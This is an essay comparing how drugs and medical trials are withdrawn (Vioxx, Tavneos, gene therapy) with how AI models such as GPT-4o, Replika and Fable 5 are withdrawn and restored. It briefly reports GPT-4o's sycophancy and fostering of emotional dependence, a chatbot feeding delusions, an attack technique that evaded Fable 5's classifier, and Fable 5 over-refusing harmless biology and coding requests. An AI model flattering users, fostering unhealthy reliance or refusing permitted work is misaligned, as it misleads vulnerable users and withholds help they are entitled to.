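Access to a hosted AI model is easier to take back than a drug treatment. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, while no drug company could return its patients' bodies to their condition before treatment.

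Withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove the copies people already have. The closest counterpart in medicine is gene therapy, which also remains in patients after the sponsor has stopped. But the gene therapy RGX-121 is in 32 people whose doctors know who they are, and it does not spread to anyone else, while anyone with a copy of the open-weight model WizardLM-2 can make another.

The lasting effects are harder to compare. Most people who received a flattering answer from GPT-4o presumably ignored it or came to no harm, whereas TGN1412 injured the men who took it. But roughly 214 million people probably used the GPT-4o update, and if it did lasting harm to just one in a million of them, it harmed about 214 people, over 30 times as many as TGN1412 injured. OpenAI could restore the old model for every user within a day, but it would not know which of them had been harmed.

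## Withdrawing a drug or a model already in wide use

The easiest way to stop a drug already on general sale is for the manufacturer to withdraw it, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. If the manufacturer refuses, the FDA usually has to offer it a hearing, and doctors can keep prescribing the drug in the meantime. The operator of a hosted AI model can cut off every customer within hours, but that leaves customers little time to find a replacement.

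### How an approved drug leaves the market

If a company does not withdraw a drug on its own, FDA can tell it that a problem seems serious enough to take the drug off the market, and ask it to do so and waive its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, FDA ends the approval and publishes a notice briefly stating both sides' reasons, according to eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*.

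If the company refuses, FDA can propose to withdraw approval itself. It may argue that the drug is unsafe, that new evidence undermines the earlier case for its safety, that there is too little evidence it works, or that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The company can then request a hearing. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees FDA, can suspend approval before the hearing, but only on finding an imminent hazard to public health. A secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug.

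Even after a drug's approval ends, removing tablets from warehouses and pharmacies takes a recall, which FDA's *Drug Recalls* describes as a voluntary action by a company. FDA can order recalls of medical devices and of biological products such as vaccines, but not of most prescription drugs, according to a statement by the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted by RAPS. Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* reports that Congress made an exception for controlled substances during the opioid crisis.

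In a recall, the company tells wholesalers and pharmacies to stop supplying the drug and return their stock. The company or the regulator also writes to doctors, who have to find each patient another treatment. If the recall goes no further than pharmacies, patients still have any supply left at home.

Withdrawing a drug can be slow when the company resists, as with Tavneos, which treats a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. On January 16, 2026, FDA asked the manufacturer, an Amgen subsidiary, to withdraw it. BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos* reports that Amgen refused on January 28. Sarepta had similarly refused at first to stop shipping a gene therapy in 2025.

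FDA's drug centre then formally proposed to withdraw approval. FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* alleges that study staff who knew which patients had received the drug manipulated the main trial's results to make it look effective. FDA was also increasingly worried about liver injuries. Public Citizen reported that the agency had found 76 that Tavneos had probably caused, eight of them in patients who died. Amgen maintains that the drug works and that patients have very few alternatives. Tavneos was still on sale on July 23, more than six months after FDA's first request, when Amgen (2026) submitted data to support its request for a hearing.

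European regulators opened a review on January 29 and also concluded that the trial data were misleading. The European Commission revoked Tavneos's authorisation on August 4, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Tavneos*. The agency advised doctors to start no new patients on the drug and to switch existing ones to other treatments. Until patients stopped taking it, doctors were to test their patients' livers every two or four weeks, depending on how long each patient had been on the drug.

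FDA has less power to stop a drug after approval because the law gives the company more protection. During a trial, FDA can impose a hold by telephone simply because it has too little information. After approval, the company may keep selling the drug until FDA has justified a withdrawal, and a court can overturn the withdrawal if FDA doesn't follow the required procedure. An appeals court did so in 1974, after FDA withdrew approval of hormone pellets for animals without giving the manufacturers a proper chance of a hearing (Environmental Law Reporter's *Hess & Clark v. Food & Drug Administration* summarises the ruling). Anthropic had much less protection when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June, although far more people had access to Fable 5 than take most drugs.

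The extra protection makes sense because wrongly withdrawing an approved drug takes treatment away from patients who may be doing well on it, while wrongly stopping a trial only delays a drug that few people have. This is a weaker argument for letting new patients start the drug during the hearing.

### Vioxx: from approval to withdrawal

Painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocked mainly COX-2, which is active in inflamed tissue, and was easier on the stomach. But COX-2 also helps the body make prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent blood clots, so blocking it could plausibly cause heart attacks.

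FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. The agency's data on about 5,000 patients who had taken the drug showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). But David Graham, a scientist in FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee that one of Merck's studies before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Both accounts could be right if that study recorded only a few heart attacks, which would barely show in the combined data.

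In June 2000 FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers but more heart attacks, about five times as many by Graham's account. Unless the difference was chance, either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and VIGOR had no placebo group to show which. Merck said naproxen was protective, but that probably didn't explain the whole difference. Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, and aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents fewer than half.

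FDA discussed VIGOR with outside advisers in February 2001 and added the results to the label in April 2002, almost two years after receiving them. Graham told the Senate that the new text was not in the label's "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

The trial that settled the question had a different purpose. Merck wanted to know whether Vioxx would stop polyps from returning in the colon, and in a trial called APPROVe, patients took either 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo every day for up to three years. A committee that did not know who was taking what checked each suspected heart attack, stroke or blood clot. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) published the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*:

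| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Total years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11, so Vioxx may have raised the risk by as little as a fifth or tripled it. At the measured rates, Vioxx caused one extra event for every 139 patients who took it for a year. A doctor with 50 such patients would have seen one extra case in just under three years, along with about one that would have happened anyway, which is too few for any doctor to have detected the problem.

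On September 30, 2004, Merck stopped the trial on the advice of its safety board and steering committee, and withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The trial had only about two months left, so stopping it did little for its patients. The withdrawal mattered much more to the 2 million people who, according to Merck, were taking the drug at the time (Connecticut Public, 2004).

The FDA had not asked for the withdrawal and had not yet examined the new data in depth. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, believed the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but said withdrawing it was the responsible choice because patients had alternatives. Vioxx sales had reached $2.5 billion in 2003, and Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the withdrawal, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

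*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), a longer follow-up of the same patients, counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio between the groups did not change much over time. The data fit a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug, although the increase in that last year was not statistically significant. These results were less reassuring for people who had taken Vioxx for a few weeks than the earlier ones, in which the extra risk seemed to begin only after 18 months of treatment.

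### Should FDA have acted sooner?

Merck estimated that more than 84 million people worldwide had taken Vioxx, and ConsumerAffairs put the number of Americans at about 20 million. Graham applied the risks found in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to American users and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, of which 30% to 40% were probably fatal. One of Graham's superiors at FDA disputed the estimates at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004), and Merck said there was no reliable way to count such cases. Graham also had a lower estimate of nearly 28,000, from a study of 1.4 million members of a health insurer. The study compared Vioxx mainly with a rival drug, Celebrex, according to BioSpace's *Vioxx May Have Caused 140,000 Heart Attacks, FDA Scientist Says*.

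A rough check suggests that Graham's larger figures are on the high side. If 2 million people worldwide had taken Vioxx throughout its five years and four months on sale, their treatment would have totaled about 10.7 million years. At the rates in APPROVe, that gives 77,000 extra events, including strokes and clots as well as heart attacks. For Graham's American total to be right, more people must have taken Vioxx in earlier years, or typical users must have been at greater risk than the trial's patients. Both are possible, since APPROVe excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous year, and some Americans took the higher dose. The number of deaths is even less certain, because the same number of people died in both groups of the trial. But even a tenth of Graham's lowest estimate, nearly 28,000, would be about 2,800 people.

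Graham thought FDA should have banned the high dose after VIGOR, and blamed the drug centre's structure, culture and scientific standards for failures of this kind. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to restrict it later, so it had an interest in finding nothing wrong. He thought the centre treated the drug industry as a client and safety after approval as an afterthought. FDA also treated an approved drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it was not. That standard makes sense for deciding whether a new drug works, because it keeps useless drugs off the market, but when FDA applies it to harm from a drug already on sale, patients bear the risk while researchers gather proof. Graham said that eight days before the withdrawal, senior FDA staff still saw no Vioxx safety problem that needed attention.

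An FDA spokesperson defended the agency's actions as appropriate in California Healthline's *Merck Recall of Arthritis Medication Vioxx Prompts New Questions on FDA Effectiveness*. This defence is much stronger for the ordinary 25 mg dose than for the high one. In 2000 the evidence against 25 mg was thin and conflicting, and some patients' stomachs could not tolerate other painkillers. But VIGOR had tested the high dose directly. In 2001 the FDA could have pressed Merck to stop selling that dose while a placebo-controlled trial measured the heart risk, and most patients would have lost little.

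### How long withdrawals usually take

Vioxx stayed on sale for just over four years after FDA received the VIGOR results, which is not unusual. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reports a median of six years from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal in any country, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

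In 71% of the 462 withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand was no stronger than case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. Randomised trials supported only 27 of the withdrawals, so the evidence against Vioxx was unusually good. Case reports can work well for injuries that are rare in people who don't take the drug, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult, and liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. They are almost useless for detecting that a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks, because doctors also see many heart attacks in people who don't take it.

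The share of withdrawals that relied on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group included only 26 drugs. Newer drugs also left the market sooner after launch, partly because the review could include a drug launched in 2003 only if it was withdrawn within about ten years, while a drug launched in 1953 had 60. Faster reporting did not lead to faster withdrawal after the first report. The review cannot show how many early reports were false alarms, because it covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn.

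Only 43 of the drugs left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country. Some countries may never have sold a drug that others withdrew, but weak monitoring probably also explains some of the gaps, especially in Africa, where countries withdrew 63 of the drugs, compared with 309 in Europe. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, a later study, found that some withdrawn drugs remained on the lists that guide what national health services buy, so a patient's protection may depend on where they live.

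### Switching off a model that customers have built on

To withdraw a hosted AI model, the provider has to close every route customers use to reach it, but it has no stock to collect.

| Route | How access ends | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The provider removes the model from the app or substitutes another | A different model answers |
| Programming interface | The provider rejects requests that name the model | The customer's software receives an error |
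| Third-party cloud | The cloud company disables the model on its own service | Access may end at a different time |
| Fixed version in a customer's product | The provider disables that exact version | The product may fail until engineers choose another |

A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests straight to the model. Many customers set their product to use one exact version of the model, so that updates do not change how the product behaves. If that version is faulty, rolling back to an earlier one does not help these customers, so the provider must also disable the faulty version.

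Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. When the government lifted its controls on June 30, Anthropic announced that it would restore Fable 5 to its own app and developer platform the next day, but promised only to restore it to the cloud services "as quickly as possible".

Switching off a model is faster than recalling a drug because every new answer has to come from a server that the provider or its cloud partner controls. A patient may still have tablets after a recall, which prolongs the exposure but leaves some time to see a doctor. A company that relies on a model has no stock of answers to use after the shutdown. If an insurer's model reads 10,000 claims a day and goes offline, and engineers need three days to adapt another one, 30,000 claims pile up. An AI agent may also stop halfway through a job, for instance after moving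 only some of a company's records to a new database.

Customers can prepare by writing software that falls back on a second model when the first stops responding. Switching often requires more than changing the model's name in the code, because the second model may respond differently to the same instructions or format its answers in a way the software cannot read. Engineers need to test the fallback in advance. An older model from the same provider may need fewer changes, but an order against that provider could take both offline.

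If the danger is not urgent, the provider can reduce disruption by refusing new customers first and giving existing ones a deadline. European regulators took a similar approach with patients on Tavneos. Anthropic could not do this in June because the export order took effect immediately.

### Replacements with the same fault

Some patients who stopped taking Vioxx could switch to Celebrex, which also blocks COX-2, but researchers later found extra cardiovascular events in a trial of Celebrex too. Two models from the same company may be even more alike than two drugs of the same type, because developers often reuse training data and reward signals, and sometimes the base model. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 may also have been sycophantic, as plaintiffs now allege.

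Moving people from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 did not remove the risk that had alarmed officials, since Opus 4.8 found the same software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 handle any request that Fable 5's safety classifier blocked. This makes sense if the danger comes from Fable 5's greater ability, but if a weaker model's answer would also be dangerous, Opus 4.8 needs to refuse as well. Before a switch, a provider can check for this by giving the replacement the same test that exposed the fault in the original.

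### The cost of withdrawing something useful

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients lost possible benefits along with the risk. In Merck's APPROVe trial, polyps returned less often in patients who took Vioxx than in those on placebo, NEJM Clinician reported. The withdrawal also ended recruitment to a trial of whether the drug could stop bowel cancer from coming back. Some withdrawn products return, as the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab did, and users who had grown attached to GPT-4o pressed OpenAI to bring it back.

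A restriction narrower than withdrawal can sometimes preserve most of the benefit. For a drug, this is often a new warning on the label, which works only if doctors act on it. By Graham's account, a warning did not change how doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx. The provider of a hosted model can enforce a restriction on every request. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

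Anthropic has not published how many more, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 from attackers and about 10,000 harmless ones. The other 99% of harmless requests would still go through, whereas withdrawing the model entirely would block all of them.

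## People who depend on what is withdrawn

Losing a drug or an AI model can harm the people who depend on it, even when withdrawing it is the right decision overall. International guidelines describe what researchers owe participants when a trial ends, though participants can rarely enforce them. AI companies decide for themselves how much notice to give users and whether to keep an old model running.

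### What participants are owed after a trial

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known ethical code for medical research. Under its 2024 revision, sponsors and researchers must arrange before a trial for participants to get the treatment afterwards if they still need it and the trial finds it "beneficial and reasonably safe". The sponsor, a health service or a government may supply it. Researchers must explain these arrangements when they ask for consent, and an ethics committee must approve any exception. The 2013 version used "should" instead of "must" and did not mention safety.

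Under the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), researchers should help participants move to ordinary care and keep supplying a treatment that has shown significant benefit. They may stop supplying it once the public health system offers it, or after a period agreed before the trial.

Neither document is law in itself. In 2008 the FDA stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration and adopted a different standard, good clinical practice. US law generally does not require a sponsor to keep supplying a drug after a trial. Brazil is one of the few countries that require it in some circumstances.

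Americans can also seek an unapproved drug through expanded access, which lets a patient take it outside a trial. The patient must have a serious disease and no satisfactory alternative, the likely benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with trials. FDA authorises almost all requests, but it can put expanded access on hold and cannot make a company provide the drug. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients bypass FDA, but not for a drug that is on clinical hold or that its maker has stopped developing. Both routes are therefore least useful to people whose trial has just been halted.

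### Trials that end in benefit, harm or doubt

The duty to keep supplying a treatment applies when a trial shows that it works. When a trial stops for harm, participants normally come off the drug unless FDA permits otherwise. They then need an explanation, medical checks and treatment for any injury. The Declaration calls for treatment and compensation for people harmed by research. European Union countries must have a system for compensating them, such as insurance. US rules require only that the consent form for research with more than minimal risk explain whether any compensation or treatment is available.

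Disputes are hardest when the overall result is poor but some participants are sure the treatment helped them. In 2004 Amgen stopped its trials of GDNF, a protein delivered by pump directly into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. A randomised trial with 34 patients had found no significant advantage over placebo, and some monkeys given high doses had developed brain damage. Several participants said they had improved and sued to keep receiving GDNF. In 2006 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's decision not to make Amgen supply the drug, partly because the company had made no contract with the participants.

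Parkinson's symptoms often improve on placebo, so a patient's own experience was weak evidence that GDNF worked. But the trial was small enough that it could have missed a benefit that only some patients got. Amgen had reasonable grounds to stop, but it was also reasonable for participants to want to accept a risk that fell only on themselves.

### Implants whose makers ran out of money

In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant made by NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld device warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication or get somewhere safe. Leggett said the implant gave her confidence and came to feel like part of her.

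After NeuroVista ran out of money, its trial participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and were willing to remortgage their house, but she eventually had to give it up. In a 2023 paper about Leggett in *Brain Stimulation*, Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook asked whether removing a device that has become part of someone's sense of self could violate their human rights.

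Leaving the implant in place would also have been risky. An implant can become infected, its battery runs down, and somebody has to maintain the software. Leggett needed a working company as well as the device, and the Declaration's duty to plan ahead does little to help participants if the sponsor no longer exists. A sponsor could set money aside before the first operation, or arrange for a hospital to take over support. Either would make trials more expensive, so a small company might decide not to run one.

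Second Sight's Argus II was a retinal implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to 60 electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received the implant. It was an approved product, so most of them were never covered by rules on what happens after a trial. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that patients were struggling to get repairs or replacement parts. Doctors who wanted to give one patient an MRI scan could not reach the company for advice.

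Many Argus II retinal implants still worked, and nobody had ordered any of them switched off, but a patient whose glasses broke could permanently lose their artificial vision.

### Replika after February 2023

The Replika app provides an AI companion that some users treat as a friend and others as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject".

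De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika communities on Reddit. They used language models to classify the tone of each post, and a list of phrases such as "I feel alone" to find posts about mental health.

| | January 1 to February 2 | February 3 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
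| Posts that mentioned mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mentioned a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update. It seems fairly clear that the change upset these communities, but much less clear how many people it made ill, because unhappy users have more reason to post and the app had about 2.5 million users. The researchers read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 24 blamed the loss of the person's Replika.

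In a separate experiment, 320 users of AI companions imagined that their companion had been updated. Those who imagined that it had turned cold rated how much they would mourn it at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if they could go back to the old version. Among those who imagined that it had not changed, offering the old version raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. The loss was imaginary, but the results suggest that people accept a change more easily when they can reverse it.

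On March 24, seven weeks after the change to Replika, Luka gave users who had signed up before February, but not newer ones, the option of returning to their original Replikas. This resembles a hold on a drug trial that stops new enrolment but lets people already on the drug continue.

### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Old conversations opened in GPT-5 instead. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access to it.

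The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for paying customers. By August 12 all of them had it back, and he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for their work.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that newer models offered more warmth and control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could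 choose it, because free users had lost access the previous August. If one user in 20 paid, for example, the share among paying users would have been about 2%.

The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o (Small, 2026). Some users tried to build their own versions through the API. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve for the model as they would for a friend.

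The two removals are some of the best evidence of how people react when a company takes away a model they have used for a long time. Neither was a halt like the rollback of GPT-4o's sycophantic update, because OpenAI did not present either one as a safety measure.

### What the protesters had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks; some did both. One user had named their chatbot Rui and said that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another had built a creative business around the model.

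Lai also found that people who objected to losing their choice of model were more likely to write about users' rights. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 16 (52%) discussed rights, compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This may partly reflect wording, since calling a change forced is already close to making a claim about rights.

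A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covered both removals. It collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the user's relationship with it, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice did not prevent a protest and may have given people time to organise one.

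Neither study shows how most users felt. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each, while ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out. People who switched to GPT-5 without complaint, or were glad to, would rarely have used the hashtag.

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times on three models, and an automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 10.

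| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy between the models was small enough to be chance. The gap in recognising a crisis was largest in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early exchanges and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. This evidence suggests that the change of model made some vulnerable users safer, although GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

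The test is weaker evidence on whether users were wrong to miss GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation, and many paying users would have moved to a larger one. A ten-message script also cannot reproduce a year of conversations. Someone who had learned how GPT-4o would respond to them on a bad night lost that familiarity, even if a stranger would have rated the new answers just as kind.

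### Businesses that lost Fable 5

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, its business customers got no notice. Most had only three days to start relying on it, while GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Customers whose software had moved to Fable 5 automatically were probably at greatest risk, since they may have had no plan for losing it. An outage like this can also harm people who never chose the model and may not know it exists, such as patients at a hospital whose software stops working.

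Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently when it returned on July 1, so a business that had waited for it had to test its software again, much as it would have with a new model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model refused basic biology questions, besides blocking more coding requests. Anthropic said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

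### What AI providers now promise

| Provider and product | Promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | At least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews | Notice can be shorter for safety or legal compliance |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | "Plenty of notice" for GPT-4o | In practice, 15 days for most users |
| Anthropic, public models | At least 60 days' notice | Cannot prevent a government order |
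| Anthropic, model weights | Preserved for at least the company's lifetime | No promise to keep the models running |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 | Still open to paying users after retirement, and on the API by request | No such promise for other models |

These promises are easy to change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the 60-day minimum, but an undated version of the policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised six months and guaranteed each model for at least a year from launch. OpenAI appears to have given less notice than its policy requires. According to its list of retirements, it announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o would leave the API on January 14, 2027, which is three months' notice, although GPT-4o does not seem to be a preview or a specialised version. The list gives no safety or legal reason, and a developer on OpenAI's forum complained about a shutdown "without required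 notice".

Large customers tend to get more time. Organisations on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o in versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks until April 3, 2026, seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The extra time makes sense if the aim is to protect working software, but individual subscribers probably needed it more if the aim is to protect people who might be distressed.

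Anthropic can bring a retired model back if it keeps the weights, as it promises to in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Running a model costs much more than storing it. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose Opus 3 as the first retired model to keep available because users and researchers were unusually fond of it.

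A promise that lasts for the company's lifetime would not have helped Leggett or the Argus II patients, who lost support when companies failed. People who depend on an open-weight model are safer in this respect because they can keep their copy whatever happens to the developer. Microsoft could not recall WizardLM-2 because people had already downloaded copies.

### Does dependence create a duty?

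Researchers owe something to trial participants partly because participants take risks to produce knowledge that benefits others. This argument is weaker for ChatGPT's subscribers, who did not volunteer for an experiment, although OpenAI did use their feedback to improve its models. A better argument is that OpenAI encouraged them to rely on GPT-4o. It made the model the default for more than a year, charged for access and gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats. This made leaving harder in ways that users could not easily have foreseen.

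The reply is that the dependence may itself be the harm. OpenAI has said that one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o is less "unhealthy" emotional reliance, and several lawsuits blame GPT-4o for deaths. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the campaign to save GPT-4o a symptom of the dependence. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Wu, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

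Protest is poor evidence for either side, because people object to losing things that are good for them as well as things that are bad for them. Leggett's distress, for example, did not show that her implant had harmed her. To find out whether a model is good or bad for its heavy users, a company would have to compare how they fare with it and without it. OpenAI could have done this before retiring GPT-4o by moving randomly chosen volunteers to a newer model a few months early and comparing their sleep, mood and social contact with those of volunteers who kept GPT-4o.

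Even if the dependence was harmful, OpenAI would still have owed users a careful withdrawal, because stopping suddenly can itself cause harm. In 2019, for example, the FDA warned that suddenly stopping opioid painkillers in dependent patients had led to severe withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. It advised doctors to cut the dose generally by no more than 10% to 25% every two to four weeks. Baclofen, a drug for severe muscle spasms, can be even more dangerous to stop. If a pump that delivers it to the spine suddenly fails, the patient can develop a high fever and organ failure, and may die. A regulator that wanted either drug off the market would still have to let existing patients taper.

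A provider could withdraw a chatbot in a similar way. It could close the model to new users, then let existing users try the replacement alongside it for a few months while limiting use of the old model a little more each month. It could also help people save their conversations and tell them where to find support. Platformer argues for at least several months' notice unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether gradual withdrawal reduces distress. A few more months could be dangerous for someone whose delusions a chatbot is feeding, so a provider might need to move such users sooner, with more help.

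How long a provider can wait before withdrawing something also depends on who bears the risk. A person who keeps taking an opioid or talking to GPT-4o for another month mostly risks their own health, and can weigh that against the pain of stopping. If officials were right about Fable 5, it endangered strangers whose computers an attacker might break into. Its customers could not accept that risk for them, so they had a much weaker claim to more time, though they could still expect help moving to another model.

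## Halting a whole class of treatments or AI systems

When one treatment injures people, regulators have to decide whether to stop others like it. They have a strong reason to do so if the treatments act on the body in the same way or share a component, such as the virus that carries a gene into cells. Regulators sometimes also stop similar treatments because nobody knows what caused the injury, and therefore which treatments are safe. The FDA has halted groups of trials for all of these reasons since 2002, and some American politicians now want to halt groups of AI systems.

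A class halt can protect people before anyone in their own trial gets hurt. It also stops some harmless treatments, and a wider class usually includes more of them.

### Gene therapy for boys without an immune system

X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, or SCID-X1, is an inherited disease that affects boys almost exclusively. Patients lack a working gene for the common gamma chain, a part of several receptors that immune cells need to develop. Without treatment, they usually die of infections in early childhood. A bone marrow transplant from a matched sibling works well, but most patients have no such donor.

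In 1999 Alain Fischer's group at the Necker hospital in Paris began treating infants with a gene therapy. The doctors took stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add a working gene, and returned the cells to his body. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's DNA, so every descendant of a corrected cell is corrected too. According to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003), nine of the 11 children developed a working immune system, with T cells appearing within two or three months. Maher's *More gene therapy trials halted* reported that many scientists considered this the first clear success of gene therapy.

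One boy, treated at one month old, recovered from chickenpox 30 months after treatment but had T-cell leukaemia four months later. A second boy, treated at three months old, had normal T-cell counts 31 months after treatment but had leukaemia by month 34. They had been the youngest and healthiest children in the trial.

### How the inserted gene caused leukaemia

The retrovirus inserted its DNA at more or less random places. In both boys' leukaemia cells, it had landed in or next to LMO2, a gene that is inactive in mature T cells and can cause leukaemia if switched on. The virus carried enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of nearby genes. *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems* explains that enhancers can also act on genes some distance away. They were meant to drive the new gene, but they also activated LMO2.

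Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, estimated that only about one insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to LMO2 to do this. But a child who received 100 million modified cells would have about 1,000 with an insertion that close. Most of these cells never became cancerous, probably because leukaemia needs further mutations as well.

Coincidence was a poor explanation for even the first case. About 3.7 children in 100,000 develop acute lymphoblastic leukaemia each year, so the chance of at least one case among nine children in three years was roughly one in 1,000. In December 2002, NIH's advisers nevertheless treated the first case as a random event. That boy had a family history of childhood cancer, which offered another possible cause. The advisers changed their minds after a second case involving the same gene.

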